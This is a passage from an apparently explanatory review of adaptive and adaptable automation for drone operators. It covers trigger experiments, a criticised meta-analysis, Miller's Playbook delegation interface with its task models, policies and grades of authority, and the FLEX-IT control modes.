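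Ruff and colleagues recommended a follow-up with a yoked control, in which each person in the control group receives the exact sequence of changes that another person's performance produced. Suppose the first participant falls behind, so the level of automation rises after three minutes and falls again after seven. The second participant gets the same changes at the same times, however well or badly they are doing. If the people whose own performance drives the changes still do better, the reason must be that the help was matched to the person.

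Yoking has a limitation in a scripted mission. If the pictures pile up at minute three for everyone, the first participant's sequence will suit the second fairly well. The comparison then measures the benefit of responding to the individual but omits any benefit of responding to the mission. A third group with changes at random times would help measure the benefit of responding to the mission.

Earlier studies gave good reason to suspect that switching between manual and automatic control has effects by itself. Prinzel and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh in which pilots and non-pilots alike missed fewer failures after a temporary return to manual control. Repeated returns gave a longer-lasting benefit. They also cite an experiment by Hadley and colleagues (1998), who switched a tracking task between manual and automatic on a fixed timetable rather than in response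 to a trigger. The nine participants tracked most accurately with the shortest cycle, 15 seconds, but rated that condition as more work.

Prinzel and colleagues had already run an experiment with both kinds of control group, using the EEG engagement index instead of task performance. Thirty-six students did a joystick tracking task while counting high-pitched tones among low ones. For 12 of them, the computer compared the engagement index with the student's own average over a five-minute baseline. Under negative feedback, it automated the tracking when the index was above the baseline and handed it back when the index was below. As Freeman had recommended, this rule used the level of the index and not just its direction. Another 12 students were yoked to members of the first group, and the last 12 got random sequences with a similar number of switches.

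The group whose own brain activity controlled the switching tracked more accurately than either of the other groups and rated the workload lower. Their brains also responded more strongly to the tones, which usually means the main task has left attention to spare. The yoked group had exactly the same switches, so switching alone can't explain the difference. This is the best evidence available that a trigger can add a benefit beyond that of the switching itself. But it comes from 12 people per group doing a simple laboratory task with automation that was either fully on or fully off, whereas a drone operator has several tasks competing for attention.

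Wilson and Russell's 2007 experiment used a task closer to that job. Participants supervised four uncrewed aircraft and used a set of rules to choose targets to bomb. The computer estimated each participant's state from brain activity, heart activity and eye movements. When the estimate passed a threshold, the computer slowed the approach to the targets, which gave the participant more time to judge them, and made messages about the aircraft's condition easier to reach. Performance improved by about 50 percent compared with no help. O'Hara and Higgins point out that a gain over unaided work may come from the help itself and not from its timing. Slowing the task also differs from raising the level of automation, and may not be possible in a real mission.

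### Mixed results when the workload changes

O'Hara and Higgins review several other experiments that adjusted the automation according to task load, the amount of work the mission presents. The results vary more than the early enthusiasm suggested.

De Visser and Parasuraman (2011) gave participants adaptive help only when they had many vehicles to supervise. Compared with static help, it improved situation awareness, self-confidence and trust and lowered workload, but people did not detect more targets. In a ground-robot simulation, Cosenzo and colleagues (2010) found that when the work suddenly increased, threat detection suffered less with adaptive than with static automation, but no less than with manual control. When the work decreased again, adaptive automation did better than both. Workload ratings did not differ in either case, perhaps because even the easy periods were demanding.

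A follow-up by Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2011) was less favourable. More automation helped at every task load, but the switching itself harmed performance when the load was high, which is when adaptive automation is meant to switch. Di Nocera, Camilli and Terenzi (2007) found a similar disruption in the video game Tetris, using automation that showed where a falling block would land. Switching this aid on or off interrupted players as they mentally rotated the blocks, although at the hardest setting they did better when it switched on than when it switched off.

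Taylor and colleagues (2013) offer a partial explanation for these differences. Their participants drove a simulated ground vehicle while detecting threats and watching a map. Adaptive automation did better than static automation when it assisted with the kind of mental work that was overloading the person. When it assisted with something else, it was much less effective and sometimes increased workload. Automation can therefore start at the right moment but help with the wrong task. For example, software that labels pictures would save time for a drone operator who is struggling with the radio, but would otherwise help little.

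### Situation awareness

A 2004 experiment by Kaber and Endsley supports a narrower conclusion than the one researchers often cite it for, which is that adaptive automation improves situation awareness. Parasuraman and colleagues cite it this way when explaining why they found no significant advantage for adaptive over static automation on their own awareness questions. In Kaber and Endsley's experiment, students tracked and eliminated moving targets on a screen while also monitoring a gauge. The automation of the target task changed between low, intermediate and high levels during the trial, and the experiment compared this with fully manual and fully automatic operation.

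According to O'Hara and Higgins's summary, the level of automation mostly determined both performance on the targets and situation awareness. Low levels gave the best performance and intermediate levels the best awareness. Changing the allocation affected workload and performance on the gauge. The results support using intermediate levels to improve awareness and varying the allocation to free some attention. They don't show whether a system that reacts to its operator improves awareness, because the changes followed a timetable that the experimenters had fixed in advance.

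Another timetable experiment had a similar result. Jou, Yenn and Yang (2011) had graduate students shut down a simulated nuclear reactor with five different amounts of automation. With more automation, the students generally performed better and reported less workload, but knew less about what was going on. If awareness depends mainly on how much the machine is doing, an adaptive system can protect it only by spending enough time at the lower levels of automation. That would make the upward drift of some triggers more serious than it first appears.

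O'Hara and Higgins conclude from the research as a whole that adaptive automation generally improves task performance and operators' understanding of the automation. They acknowledge weaknesses in some of the comparisons. In one driving study, the adaptive system gave alerts while the static system only showed a display, so the alerts alone might explain the better lane-keeping. They also found that the nuclear industry had mostly avoided the question of what should trigger a change in automation. The flexible systems then in development changed their automation when the operator told them to, and O'Hara and Higgins thought other triggers unlikely in the near future.

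### The pooled estimates

Most groups in this field's experiments have about a dozen members, so a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many experiments, should help. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies published between 2000 and 2025. The estimates are in Hedges' g, the difference between two conditions in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. A positive value favours adaptive automation.

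| Outcome | Estimated g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Trust | 0.40 | Wider, not stated |

A g of 0.35 means that the average person with adaptive automation does better than about 64 percent of people without it. This average benefit is moderate, but participants performed better with adaptive automation in only around half of the studies.

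The figures, however, include some of the benefit of automation in general as well as the benefit of adapting, because Johnson accepted either manual control or static automation as the comparison. In the 2009 reconnaissance experiment, for example, the adaptive aid raised the share of map changes noticed by 35 percentage points over manual control but by only 15 over the static aid. Johnson also included systems in which the user does the switching, so the estimates cover adaptable as well as adaptive automation.

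The numbers themselves may be unreliable. The paper doesn't list the 35 studies, so readers can't check or repeat the calculation. According to its methods section, the paper reports statistics on how much results vary between studies, but its results section gives none. The three confidence intervals it gives have exactly the same width, which would be unlikely for outcomes measured in different sets of studies. Two of the experiments it cites on workload, by Park and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, are missing from its reference list.

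The same caution applies to the paper's ranking of triggers, which sounds like its most useful finding. Johnson reports the largest benefits when the automation responded to the operator's state, smaller ones when it responded to events, and the smallest and least consistent when it responded to performance. Two of the experiments above fit this ranking. Prinzel and colleagues found a benefit from a physiological trigger, while the ALOA test of a performance trigger found no significant difference. But two small experiments are weak evidence. Johnson gives no estimate for any of the three groups and concludes by calling for the study-level data needed to compare them.

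Preserving manual skill was one of the original reasons for varying the level of automation, but the studies had almost no data on it to pool. None measured whether operators kept their skills over the long term. Two tested people on the manual task after they had used the automation. One found no difference between adaptive and static help. The other found a slight decline after adaptive help, because the automation had taken over the critical parts of the task and left people less practice.

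## How does a person give orders through Playbook?

With adaptable automation, giving orders is part of the operator's work, and the operator at the drone station had to do it in the busiest minute of the mission. Delegating a task has little point if giving the order takes longer than doing the task. Playbook is meant to let operators give short orders when they have little time and detailed ones when the details matter.

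According to Miller, Funk and colleagues (2002), in *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams*, each military drone then flying over Afghanistan reportedly needed four or five people to control it, often with joysticks. The US defence research agency DARPA wanted one person to control five or more drones, which would cut the number of people per aircraft at least twentyfold. Playbook's developers needed another method of control, because one person cannot steer five aircraft by joystick.

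### Delegation between people

Christopher Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, lists six requirements for delegating work to a subordinate:

1. The supervisor stays responsible for the outcome and keeps the authority that goes with that responsibility.
2. The supervisor can give detailed instructions or only loose guidelines.
3. The subordinate knows the work well enough to take over a useful share of it.
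4. The supervisor knows what the subordinate can and cannot do, and gives more explicit instructions and closer oversight where there is doubt.
5. Both share a language for tasks, goals and constraints, which is easy to use and suits different situations and amounts of time.
6. The order sets the limits within which the subordinate may decide. The subordinate may still have to check in before certain steps, but wider limits save the supervisor more work.

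A simple autopilot falls short mainly in its flexibility and the language it accepts. A pilot can give it a heading and an altitude but can't tell it to avoid a storm and land before dark.

For the shared language, Miller borrowed from team sports. In American football, the quarterback directs the team while also playing, so his orders have to be very short. He can call a "Hail Mary", in which several players run far down the field and he throws a long pass to one of them. Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, uses this example to explain what a play is. The name stands for a goal, gaining a lot of ground, and for a limited range of ways to reach it. The players can run in countless patterns and the quarterback can throw to any of them. But if he kept the ball and ran, the play would not be a Hail Mary, even if it gained as much ground.

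A play gives the players less freedom than a goal but more than a script. The quarterback can narrow the play by telling four players exactly where to run, or use it as the starting point for a new one, such as pretending to throw a Hail Mary and then running the ball. These additions take longer to say, so he can decide how much effort to put into the order.

### From the order to the aircraft

The operator gives orders by choosing tasks on a screen and filling in their details. The user interface expresses each order in terms of the shared task model, a hierarchy of the tasks that the vehicles can perform. This model differs from the task analyses that human-factors researchers usually write, which describe what the person does.

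A planning program, the Mission Analysis Component, works from the same model. It checks whether the operator's plan is feasible with the time, fuel and aircraft available, and it can fill in whatever the operator has left open. It may use specialist software for part of this, such as a route finder.

The completed plan goes to an event handler, which makes small adjustments during the flight. For example, it might move a drone slightly off its route to keep clear of another aircraft, without replanning the mission. The vehicle's control algorithms then turn these instructions into movements of the flaps, engine and sensors. Miller treats the event handler and the control algorithms as outside Playbook itself, though Playbook can't move a vehicle without them.

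Because the screen and the planner share one task model, each task has the same definition in both. The operator may still understand a task differently, so Miller and colleagues want the model to contain only tasks that any well-trained operator should know.

One model can also support different interfaces. A senior commander with many aircraft might give orders only near the top of the hierarchy, while a captain might check every detail of a few aircraft's plans. A pilot in flight might tell an uncrewed wingman to "reconnoitre" and name an area, leaving the route and speed to the software. That order is quick to give but gives the pilot little control over how the wingman behaves.

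### Breaking a task into subtasks

Computer scientists call this kind of hierarchy a hierarchical task network. Each task has one or more methods. A method is a list of subtasks that together accomplish the task, along with any rules about their order. The planner chooses a method for the task, then a method for each subtask, and continues until it reaches tasks that the software below it can carry out directly.

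Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a ground attack by uncrewed combat aircraft. Part of their model looks like this:

- Ground attack
  - Ingress, the flight to the target area
    - Take off
    - Assemble with the other aircraft (optional)
    - Fly to the objective
  - Suppress the enemy's air defences (optional), by one of three methods
    - Artillery support
    - A decoy
    - An additional attack
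  - Attack the target
  - Egress, the flight out

In a ground attack, the aircraft may or may not assemble, and they may leave the air defences alone or suppress them in one of three ways. These two choices allow 2 × 4 = 8 outlines of the attack, before anyone has picked a target, an aircraft or a route.

Each choice also affects the others, because they draw on the same fuel, time and aircraft. The planner calculates which options each decision rules out, a technique called constraint propagation. Suppose an aircraft has fuel for 900 kilometres and the shortest round trip to the target is 700. The operator picks a gathering place that adds 120 kilometres, bringing the trip to 820. Flying as a decoy would add 100 more, for a total of 920, so the planner removes the decoy option or shows it in grey. If the operator then moves the gathering place so that it adds only 60 kilometres, the total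 with the decoy is 860 and the option becomes available again.

A planner of this kind can only combine methods that people have written, so it will never produce a clever attack that they did not foresee. But its plans follow patterns that a trained operator recognises, and an organisation can use the methods to enforce its standard procedures. Robert Goldman's *A Semantics for HTN Methods* mentions this advantage, but it also points out that the field lacked a formal account of what methods mean that would help people judge whether a method is correct, and it proposes one. The same problem applies to Playbook, whose planner Goldman had helped to build. Miller's diagram of Playbook labels the planner's output "provably correct plans", but a proof of this kind can only show that a plan agrees with the task model. If the model's author forgot to include the fact that a certain sensor doesn't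 work in the dark, the planner may assign that sensor to a night mission.

Designers of a task model also have to decide where to stop dividing tasks. Miller and colleagues use two stopping points. One is the lowest level at which an operator would want to give orders, such as moving to a position. The other, usually further down, is the lowest level the planner has to reach before other software can take over. A plan that specified a whole mission down to a flap setting of 3.17 degrees at a particular fraction of a second would be out of date before takeoff, since nobody can know the right setting until just before the aircraft needs it. In practice, the only fully detailed plan is the record of a completed mission. An order through Playbook is therefore almost always a partial plan, and it needs only enough detail for the software to complete it.

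### An order to attack an airfield

The prototype that Miller describes most fully was for planning missions before take-off, and it built on earlier simulations of unpiloted F-16 fighters. The upper half of its screen showed the plan so far. The lower half had a list of available aircraft, a space for the ones the operator had picked, and a map.

The operator first chooses one of three plays: interdiction, suppressing enemy air defences, or "airfield denial", which aims to stop the enemy using an airfield. Clicking on airfield denial opens a menu. The operator can leave the planning to the software or do more of it personally, and can add optional subtasks. The menu lists only the subtasks that are still feasible.

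Choosing a play specifies much of the mission. The task model specifies that airfield denial consists of ingress, attack and egress, and that the aircraft may suppress air defences before or during the attack. But even experienced pilots couldn't fly a mission on the words "airfield denial" alone, and the prototype also requires a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The operator selects each item from the menu before clicking on the map, so the software can record the click as, say, the staging point and not just as a position.

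The operator can now press "Finish Plan" and leave the rest to the planner, including the choice of aircraft, or specify any part of the mission in more detail. Opening the ingress task brings up a blank template with choices such as whether the aircraft fly in formation or spread out, and what altitude limits apply at take-off. Each choice leads to a new menu of feasible options one level down. Operators may stop early because they trust the planner, because the mission is simple, or because they have run out of time. A "Show Schedule" button displays what each aircraft will do and when.

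An operator could create a viable plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections, which matches the choice of play plus the four required details. That count covers only giving the order. The operator is still responsible for the outcome, and so also has to check the routes, timings and aircraft that the planner has chosen, which could easily take longer than making the selections.

If the planner can't complete the plan within the operator's limits, for instance because the aircraft doesn't have enough fuel to reach the target, it reports the problem. If it simply refused, the operator would have to work out which limit to change. In a project summary published by Navy SBIR, the US Navy's small-business research programme, Miller's company SIFT describes a later version of Playbook that could relax some of the limits and suggest a plan close to the best available.

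### Five ways to delegate

The airfield order combines two kinds of instruction, since it names a task and lists things the plan must include. Miller distinguishes five kinds in all and gives the subordinate a particular duty under each. The table adds an example of each, in which a drone photographs a bridge.

| What the supervisor provides | The subordinate's duty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A goal, meaning a state of the world | Achieve it by any available means, or report that this is impossible | "Get clear pictures of the bridge by noon" |
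| A plan, meaning a series of actions | Follow it whatever the outcome, or report that this is impossible | "Take off, fly to the bridge, photograph it and return" |
| Actions or states to avoid | Avoid them, or report that this is impossible | "Stay away from the town" |
| Actions or states to include | Perform or achieve them, or report that this is impossible | "Pass over the railway station on the way" |
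| A policy, meaning a statement of what is more and less valuable | Get as much value as possible under the policy | "Sharp pictures matter more than saving fuel" |

The difference between a goal and a plan matters when something goes wrong. Suppose the drone arrives and finds the bridge under cloud. If it was given a goal, it has to try something else, such as flying lower or waiting for a gap, whereas a drone given a plan can photograph the cloud and fly home, having done what the operator asked. A goal avoids that problem but also permits methods the operator never considered. The operator can limit those methods by adding things to avoid and include, without writing out a whole plan.

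### Giving orders through a policy

Goals and plans require a supervisor who has a particular result in mind. Sometimes a commander has to give instructions long before anyone knows what will happen, and can only say which outcomes would be better or worse. Miller's answer is a policy, a set of rules that each attach a value to some feature of a situation. The software checks which rules are true of each possible plan and compares the results. In the simplest version it adds up the values:

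$$V(p) = \sum_i w_i\, r_i(p)$$

Here $V(p)$ is the value of plan $p$, $w_i$ is the value the commander attached to rule $i$, and $r_i(p)$ is 1 if rule $i$ is true of the plan and 0 if it isn't.

The next table applies an invented policy to two plans for photographing the bridge. In plan A the aircraft flies straight across the town, and in plan B it flies around the town, which uses more fuel.

| Rule | Value | Plan A | Plan B |
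|---|---|---|---|
| The pictures arrive before noon | +50 | +50 | +50 |
| The pictures are sharp enough to identify vehicles | +30 | +30 | +30 |
| The drone flies over the town | −40 | −40 | 0 |
| The drone lands on its reserve fuel | −25 | 0 | −25 |
| Total | | 40 | 55 |

Plan B wins, so the planner would send the drone around the town. If the commander had set the penalty for flying over the town at 20 instead of 40, plan A would score 60 and win. The result depends on whether the commander considers flying over the town worse than landing on reserve fuel. The commander answers that question by filling in the numbers, perhaps without thinking about it.

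A policy also allows trade-offs. With a penalty of 40, a plan that crosses the town can still be chosen if it does well enough in other ways. An order to avoid the town rules out every such plan, so someone who means "never" should give that order and use the policy for preferences.

Miller's team developed this idea in a system that allocates capacity on a battlefield communications network, where units request more information than the network can carry. A commander writes rules that rate the importance of requests by who wants the information and by its source, destination and subject. One of Miller's sample rules gives all requests for weather information an importance of 0.2. Another gives an importance of 0.8 when the weather information is for a reconnaissance task and goes from a particular satellite to a particular division.

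Some requests fit both rules. This system checks the rules in order, usually from the most specific to the most general, and uses the value from the first match rather than adding the values. The reconnaissance request therefore gets 0.8. If the commander had put the general weather rule first, the same request would get 0.2 and might wait behind much less urgent traffic.

Requests can also include details such as how fresh, accurate or reliable the information should be. The network's controller then gets a score equal to the request's importance if it satisfies the request fully, and part of that score if it satisfies it partially. It therefore scores higher by sending a slightly older picture than by sending nothing.

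Commanders have their own superiors, and the system applies each superior's policy in turn. In Miller's example, a commander gives a request an importance of 0.9. The next commander up gives it 0.5 and has chosen to override the subordinate's value, so the importance falls to 0.5. The commander above that one gives it 0.7 and has chosen to average the two values, so the final importance is (0.5 + 0.7) ÷ 2 = 0.6. A superior can also set an upper or lower limit. Miller's team used a similar approach for airline dispatchers, whose decisions affect crew schedulers, maintenance staff, the finance department and passengers, though no single chain of command connects them all.

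### What existed and what was a proposal

Miller acknowledges that no single system offered all five kinds of delegation. The following table gives the state of each function as reported in *Delegation Architectures*, which covers work up to about 2005.

| Function | State |
|---|---|
| Choosing a task and stating what the plan must include | Working in the mission-planning prototype |
| Completing a partial plan or reporting that it is infeasible | Working in the mission-planning prototype |
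| Stating what the plan must avoid | Proposed, with fairly small changes to the interface and planner |
| Giving a goal without a task | Proposed, with a task model that also represents goals |
| Giving a policy | Partly built, in the separate communications system |
| Creating a new top-level play | Proposed |
| Giving orders to vehicles already in action | In development, with early prototypes |

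In the prototype, "airfield denial" was a task, meaning a set of actions, although it sounds like a goal. The model did not explicitly represent the result those actions were meant to achieve, so an operator could order an airfield-denial mission but could not simply order that the airfield be out of use by morning.

Orders during a flight are harder to support than orders before it. If the operator calls airfield denial for an aircraft that is already circling nearby, the software has to recognise that the take-off is unnecessary. It also has to keep checking whether the plan can still succeed, since headwinds, equipment failures or enemy action may make it impossible. In the Navy summary, SIFT says Playbook has sophisticated planning but only "minimal capabilities for execution monitoring and intervention", and proposes combining it with another system to make up for this weakness.

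The prototypes also simplified the software's authority. Miller explains that it could make any plan within the operator's limits and use any equipment it had access to, and that it submitted the plan for approval before or while carrying it out.

Neither the 2002 paper nor *Delegation Architectures* reports a test of whether the mission-planning prototype helped its users. Miller and colleagues expected it to improve awareness and performance but did not yet have a simulation rich enough to check. Experiments with simpler play-calling interfaces came soon afterwards.

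### What it costs to build

Most of the work comes before the first order. Experts have to write down a job's tasks, the methods for each, and the limits on fuel, time and equipment. Programmers have to connect the lowest-level tasks to software that can reliably perform them, and make sure a vehicle stays stable when control passes between the person and the machine. A playbook for attacking airfields is of little use for inspecting power lines, so much of this work has to be repeated for each new job. Kasmier, Merrell and colleagues try to reduce this repetition in *Ontology of Plays for Autonomous Teaming and Collaboration* by proposing a common vocabulary of plays for the US Army's uncrewed aircraft.

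The other parts are easier to reuse. One large project, P-VACS, joined Playbook to an existing control system made by the company Geneva Aerospace. Playbook was to take the operator's orders, make plans and replan when they failed, while Geneva's system flew the aircraft. The aim was to let one person with minimal training control several small drones in a city, even with frequent interruptions. According to the award record, Inknowvation's *A Playbook Approach to Variable Autonomy Control of OAV Groups*, DARPA paid $98,513 for a first phase in 2002 and $1,393,712 for a second in 2003. These sums don't give the price of Playbook itself, because the description of the first phase covers only Geneva's control system and the second phase paid for work on both. The record describes what the companies intended to build but doesn't report how well it worked. The planner is also replaceable. In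 another Navy SBIR summary, SIFT proposes using the Playbook interface with SHOP2, a separate hierarchical planner, for missions with crewed and uncrewed undersea vehicles.

The hardest knowledge to write down is what human subordinates understand without being told. A football captain doesn't have to tell his players not to shoot their opponents, and even the rule book doesn't mention it. In *Trust and Delegation*, Miller calls these unstated rules and priorities the "backplane" of an order. They keep orders short and help when a plan fails. A quarterback who can't throw the long pass may run with the ball instead, because he knows the team still wants to gain ground.

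Software has only the background rules that someone has built into it. Miller's later projects added play calling to control systems that already had some of these rules. A drone may return to a set point if it loses its radio link, or warn the operator when it has just enough fuel left to get home. But a warning during the flight comes late if the play was always going to use that much fuel. Miller therefore recommends connecting these rules to the planner, so that it flags the problem before the operator commits to the play.

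Even then, the operator has to remember which rules the software has. Miller acknowledges that a machine, like a poorly trained subordinate, can cause more work than it saves.

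## How much authority does a delegated task carry?

The Playbook prototypes let an operator give a broad order or a detailed one, but they hardly varied how far the software could act on it. Human supervisors vary this too, and may let one subordinate act alone while checking every step that another takes. In *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, written for the US Air Force in 2005, Miller argues that a system can have more automation in three ways, which a single scale of levels runs together. He illustrates them with an assistant who arranges a business trip:

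- Abstraction is how broad the task is. An assistant who can act on "get me to Los Angeles on Monday" makes more of the decisions than one who needs instructions about the booking site, the flight, the car and the hotel.
- Authority is how far the assistant may act without approval. One assistant hands over a finished itinerary with tickets, while another has to ask about every booking.
- Aggregation is how many resources come with the task. One assistant may commit $5,000 of the company's credit, and another has to ask about anything over $100.

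The task, authority and resources are not fully independent, since a broader task usually needs more resources. Authority applies to both the task and the resources. For example, an assistant may be free to choose the flights but not which budget pays for them. A full description of a delegation therefore has four parts: the task, the authority over how to do it, the resources, and the authority over how to use them.

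Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale measures only authority. One level, "acts, then always informs the person", could describe software that adjusts a camera or runs a whole mission. The later four-function model adds some information about the task, but Miller considers its functions too coarse. He would have a designer specify that the machine decides where to point the sensors and reports its decisions, rather than call information gathering "highly automated". Neither the scale nor the four-function model covers what equipment the machine may use.

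Newer scales still combine the dimensions. In *Designing by Degree*, van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) name the upper levels of an eight-level scale for military uncrewed vehicles after what the person delegates. At level 4 the machine proposes tasks and the person picks one. At level 5 the machine selects a play and gives the person some time to veto it, and at level 6 it pursues a set of goals and the person can intervene only once it has started. At level 8 it takes over a whole mission and gives the person no further information. Broader tasks always come with less oversight on this scale, so no level fits a commander who wants to delegate a whole mission but approve the plan first.

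### Seven grades of authority

Miller divides authority into seven grades. The table lists them from most to least, using the example of choosing a drone's route to a bridge.

| Grade | What the subordinate may do | The route to the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Plan and act, with no duty to report | The drone flies whatever route the software picks |
| Inform | Plan and act, then report | The same, and the operator receives a record of the route |
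| Override | Plan and act unless the supervisor steps in | The operator sees the route and can change it |
| Approval | Plan, then wait for consent before acting | The drone stays put until the operator accepts the route |
| Recommend | Suggest a plan, while the supervisor decides and chooses who carries it out | The operator may accept the suggested route and still fly it by hand |
| Monitor | Comment on the supervisor's own plan | The operator draws the route, and the software warns of a radio mast |
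| None | Nothing | The operator plans and flies alone |

Under Monitor, the person plans first and the machine criticises the plan. This has no real counterpart on the ten-level scale, where the computer's help begins with offering options. Inform gives the operator no chance to stop anything, though it is easy to mistake for a form of oversight. Miller suggests that "Report" might be a better name, since the message could just as well arrive after the job is done.

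Override and Approval correspond roughly to levels 6 and 5 of the ten-level scale, and designers can easily blur the two. Van Tuijn and colleagues propose "human-approved execution" for safety-critical actions, but in their detailed version the system also acts when a visible countdown runs out, which Miller would class as Override. An operator busy with something else could let a dangerous action go ahead by not responding.

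The right to override also gives little protection if the operator can't use it in time. Miller warns that an intervention may come too late or destabilise the system, and he leaves that problem to the supervisor. It helps to know whether the action can be undone, but none of his three dimensions records this. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), which concerns AI agents in regulated settings, treats reversibility as a property of the action, separate from who authorises it. An operator can call a drone back from a bad route but can't call back a bomb, so the same grade of authority gives much less protection in the second case.

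Approval gives more protection than Override but takes more time. Ruff and Calhoun report that in the first Air Force experiment with the ALOA simulator, participants took longer to route aircraft when automation was high, because they were checking an imperfect aid's suggestions. People may also stop checking. In a later experiment, participants using the more automated route planner missed an error that came after a series of correct routes. A supervisor who doesn't check every step can still concentrate on departures from the plan. In *Trust and Delegation*, Miller gives the example of a senior anaesthetist who reviews several subordinates' initial plans, hears occasional updates, and accepts interruptions when something deviates significantly.

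### One mission, ordered in different ways

Miller's main example is a play called "Overfly target", which sends an aircraft with a suitable sensor close enough to a target to take pictures. Its task model is short:

- Overfly target
  - Achieve airborne, by launching an aircraft or requisitioning one that is already flying
  - Fly to target
    - Fly to waypoint, repeated as often as necessary
  - Photograph target
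  - Destage, the closing stage of the mission

An operator can order this mission at three levels of abstraction. At the top level, the operator orders "overfly the bridge", and the planner chooses the aircraft, the route and everything else. At the middle level, the operator orders one subtask at a time, but the planner still chooses the aircraft for "achieve airborne" and the route for "fly to target". At the lowest level, the operator also picks every waypoint, and the software only flies the aircraft from one waypoint to the next. For a route with six waypoints, the same flight takes one order at the top level, four at the middle level, and nine at the lowest, where six waypoint orders replace "fly to target".

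Authority can then vary within the mission. In one of Miller's combinations, the machine has Approval authority for getting airborne, so it would propose an aircraft and wait for the operator to agree. It has Full authority for the flight and would choose a route and fly it without reporting. With Recommend authority for the photographs, it might suggest a camera angle over the bridge, but the operator would decide whether to use it and who should take the picture. It has Inform authority for the closing stage, so it would finish the mission and report what it had done.

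Under this combination of grades, the drone does not have to report on its flight to the bridge, so the operator may not know when it will arrive, yet the next subtask needs the operator's decision as soon as it does. A designer who sets the grades one subtask at a time can easily miss this kind of gap. Operators may also lose track of which grade applies to which subtask, which is likely to cause mode errors.

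Operators should not be able to choose every grade of authority for every task. If the operator cannot inspect individual movements of the flight controls, the machine must have Full or Inform authority over them. Policy can also limit the machine's authority. In Miller's example, a standing military rule requires a person to approve every weapons release, so the machine can have at most Approval authority over any task that includes one.

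Authority over resources is also graded. Software working for an army company might have Full authority to use the company's drone but only Approval authority over a drone that belongs to the battalion, the larger unit above it. With Full authority over the flight, the software would still have to ask before using the battalion's drone. A planner designed to avoid delay might therefore pick the company's drone even when the battalion's has a better camera.

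Van Tuijn and colleagues also arrived at mixed authority after starting with uniform levels. They built two interfaces for a fleet of uncrewed boats, one at level 4 of their scale and one at level 6, and asked two naval experts to evaluate them in a scenario that grew steadily more urgent. Neither level was clearly better throughout. The researchers then designed a mixed version in which the system gathers and interprets information largely by itself and carries out routine manoeuvres automatically, but a person controls dangerous or escalatory actions. Two more experts evaluated this version, and their preferences also varied with the situation and the stage of the decision. Four experts are too few to test the design, and the researchers list mode confusion among its drawbacks.

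### Why the arrangements have no single order

In Miller's account, the level of automation rises when abstraction, aggregation or authority rises. He gives no rule for weighing a rise in one against a fall in another, and without such a rule many pairs of arrangements have no order. Suppose two operators each control one drone on a route with six waypoints:

| | First arrangement | Second arrangement |
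|---|---|---|
| Task | Fly to waypoint | Overfly target |
| Authority over the task | Full | Approval |
| What the operator does about the route | Gives six orders | Gives one order and checks one plan |
| What the machine decides | How to fly each leg | The aircraft, the route and the pictures |

The first machine makes few decisions but acts on them without consent, while the second makes far more of the decisions. Someone worried about workload would call the second arrangement more automated, but someone worried about unapproved actions might choose the first.

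Mathematicians call this a partial order. If $x$ and $y$ are two arrangements, each with a value on the same $n$ dimensions, then

$$x \succeq y \quad\text{if and only if}\quad x_i \ge y_i \text{ for every } i = 1,\dots,n$$

For $x$ to be at least as automated as $y$, it must be at least as high on every dimension. If each is higher than the other on some dimension, the two cannot be ranked.

Even authority alone has this problem once it varies between subtasks. Overfly has four main subtasks and Miller uses seven grades of authority, which gives $7^4 = 2{,}401$ combinations. If a sequence starts with None for every subtask, and each step raises at least one grade and lowers none, it can contain at most $4 \times 6 + 1 = 25$ of these combinations. To rank all 2,401, a designer has to decide how many steps of authority over the photographs are worth one step over the flight. The designer can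 choose such weights, as a commander does when writing a policy, but the resulting number will depend on what the designer considers important.

For this reason, two experiments that compare "low" with "high" automation may have changed different things. One may have given the machine a broader task, and the other may have removed the requirement that it ask for consent, so their results could disagree without either being wrong.

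Miller hoped that his scheme would help researchers set up and compare such conditions, but his 2005 account gives only definitions and examples, with no experiment. A more detailed description does not necessarily predict performance better. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that frameworks of levels predict human performance well or help people design highly automated systems. Adding dimensions makes such a framework more precise but harder to test, because an experiment with 2,401 conditions is impractical.

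### FLEX-IT, from the control stick to spoken plays

An Air Force project called FLEX-IT (Flexible Levels of Execution – Interface Technologies) concentrated on letting pilots move quickly between broad and detailed control. *Enabling Dynamic Delegation Interactions with Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Miller, Draper and colleagues, 2013) describes the aim as giving pilots the flexibility that a supervisor has in instructing, redirecting and overriding well-trained people. *Adaptable Automation Interface for Multi-Unmanned Aerial Systems Control* (Calhoun, Draper and colleagues, 2013) evaluated a version with four control modes. These ranged from flying an aircraft by hand with stick and throttle to calling a play, for instance by voice, and having the software plan and carry out a series of tasks.

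The US Air Force's *Method and apparatus for operator supervision and direction of highly autonomous vehicles*, a patent filed in 2014, describes two kinds of control between these extremes. One is a set of automated manoeuvres that last less than a minute, such as changing to a given altitude or turning relative to a named target. The pilot can order these by speech or on the screen. The other is the "noodle", a flexible line on the map that extends from the nose of the aircraft symbol and lets the pilot shape the path ahead.

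The noodle comes in two forms. The predicted noodle shows where the aircraft is already going. The software copies the aircraft's current state, including its autopilot settings, into a simulation, runs it forward by perhaps 60 seconds in a fraction of a second, and draws the result as a curve. The directed noodle lets the pilot propose something else:

1. The pilot flips a switch so that the stick and throttle stop controlling the aircraft and start controlling the line. The autopilot keeps flying the aircraft in the meantime.
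2. Moving the stick sideways sets the change of heading, and moving it forwards or back sets the change of altitude. The throttle sets the speed, and a button on it sets how long the manoeuvre lasts.
3. The software simulates the manoeuvre and draws the path. If the pilot has asked for a turn that the aircraft can't make, the line shows what it would do when it tried.
4. The pilot presses a confirmation switch to send the segment to the autopilot, and can then add another segment at its end.

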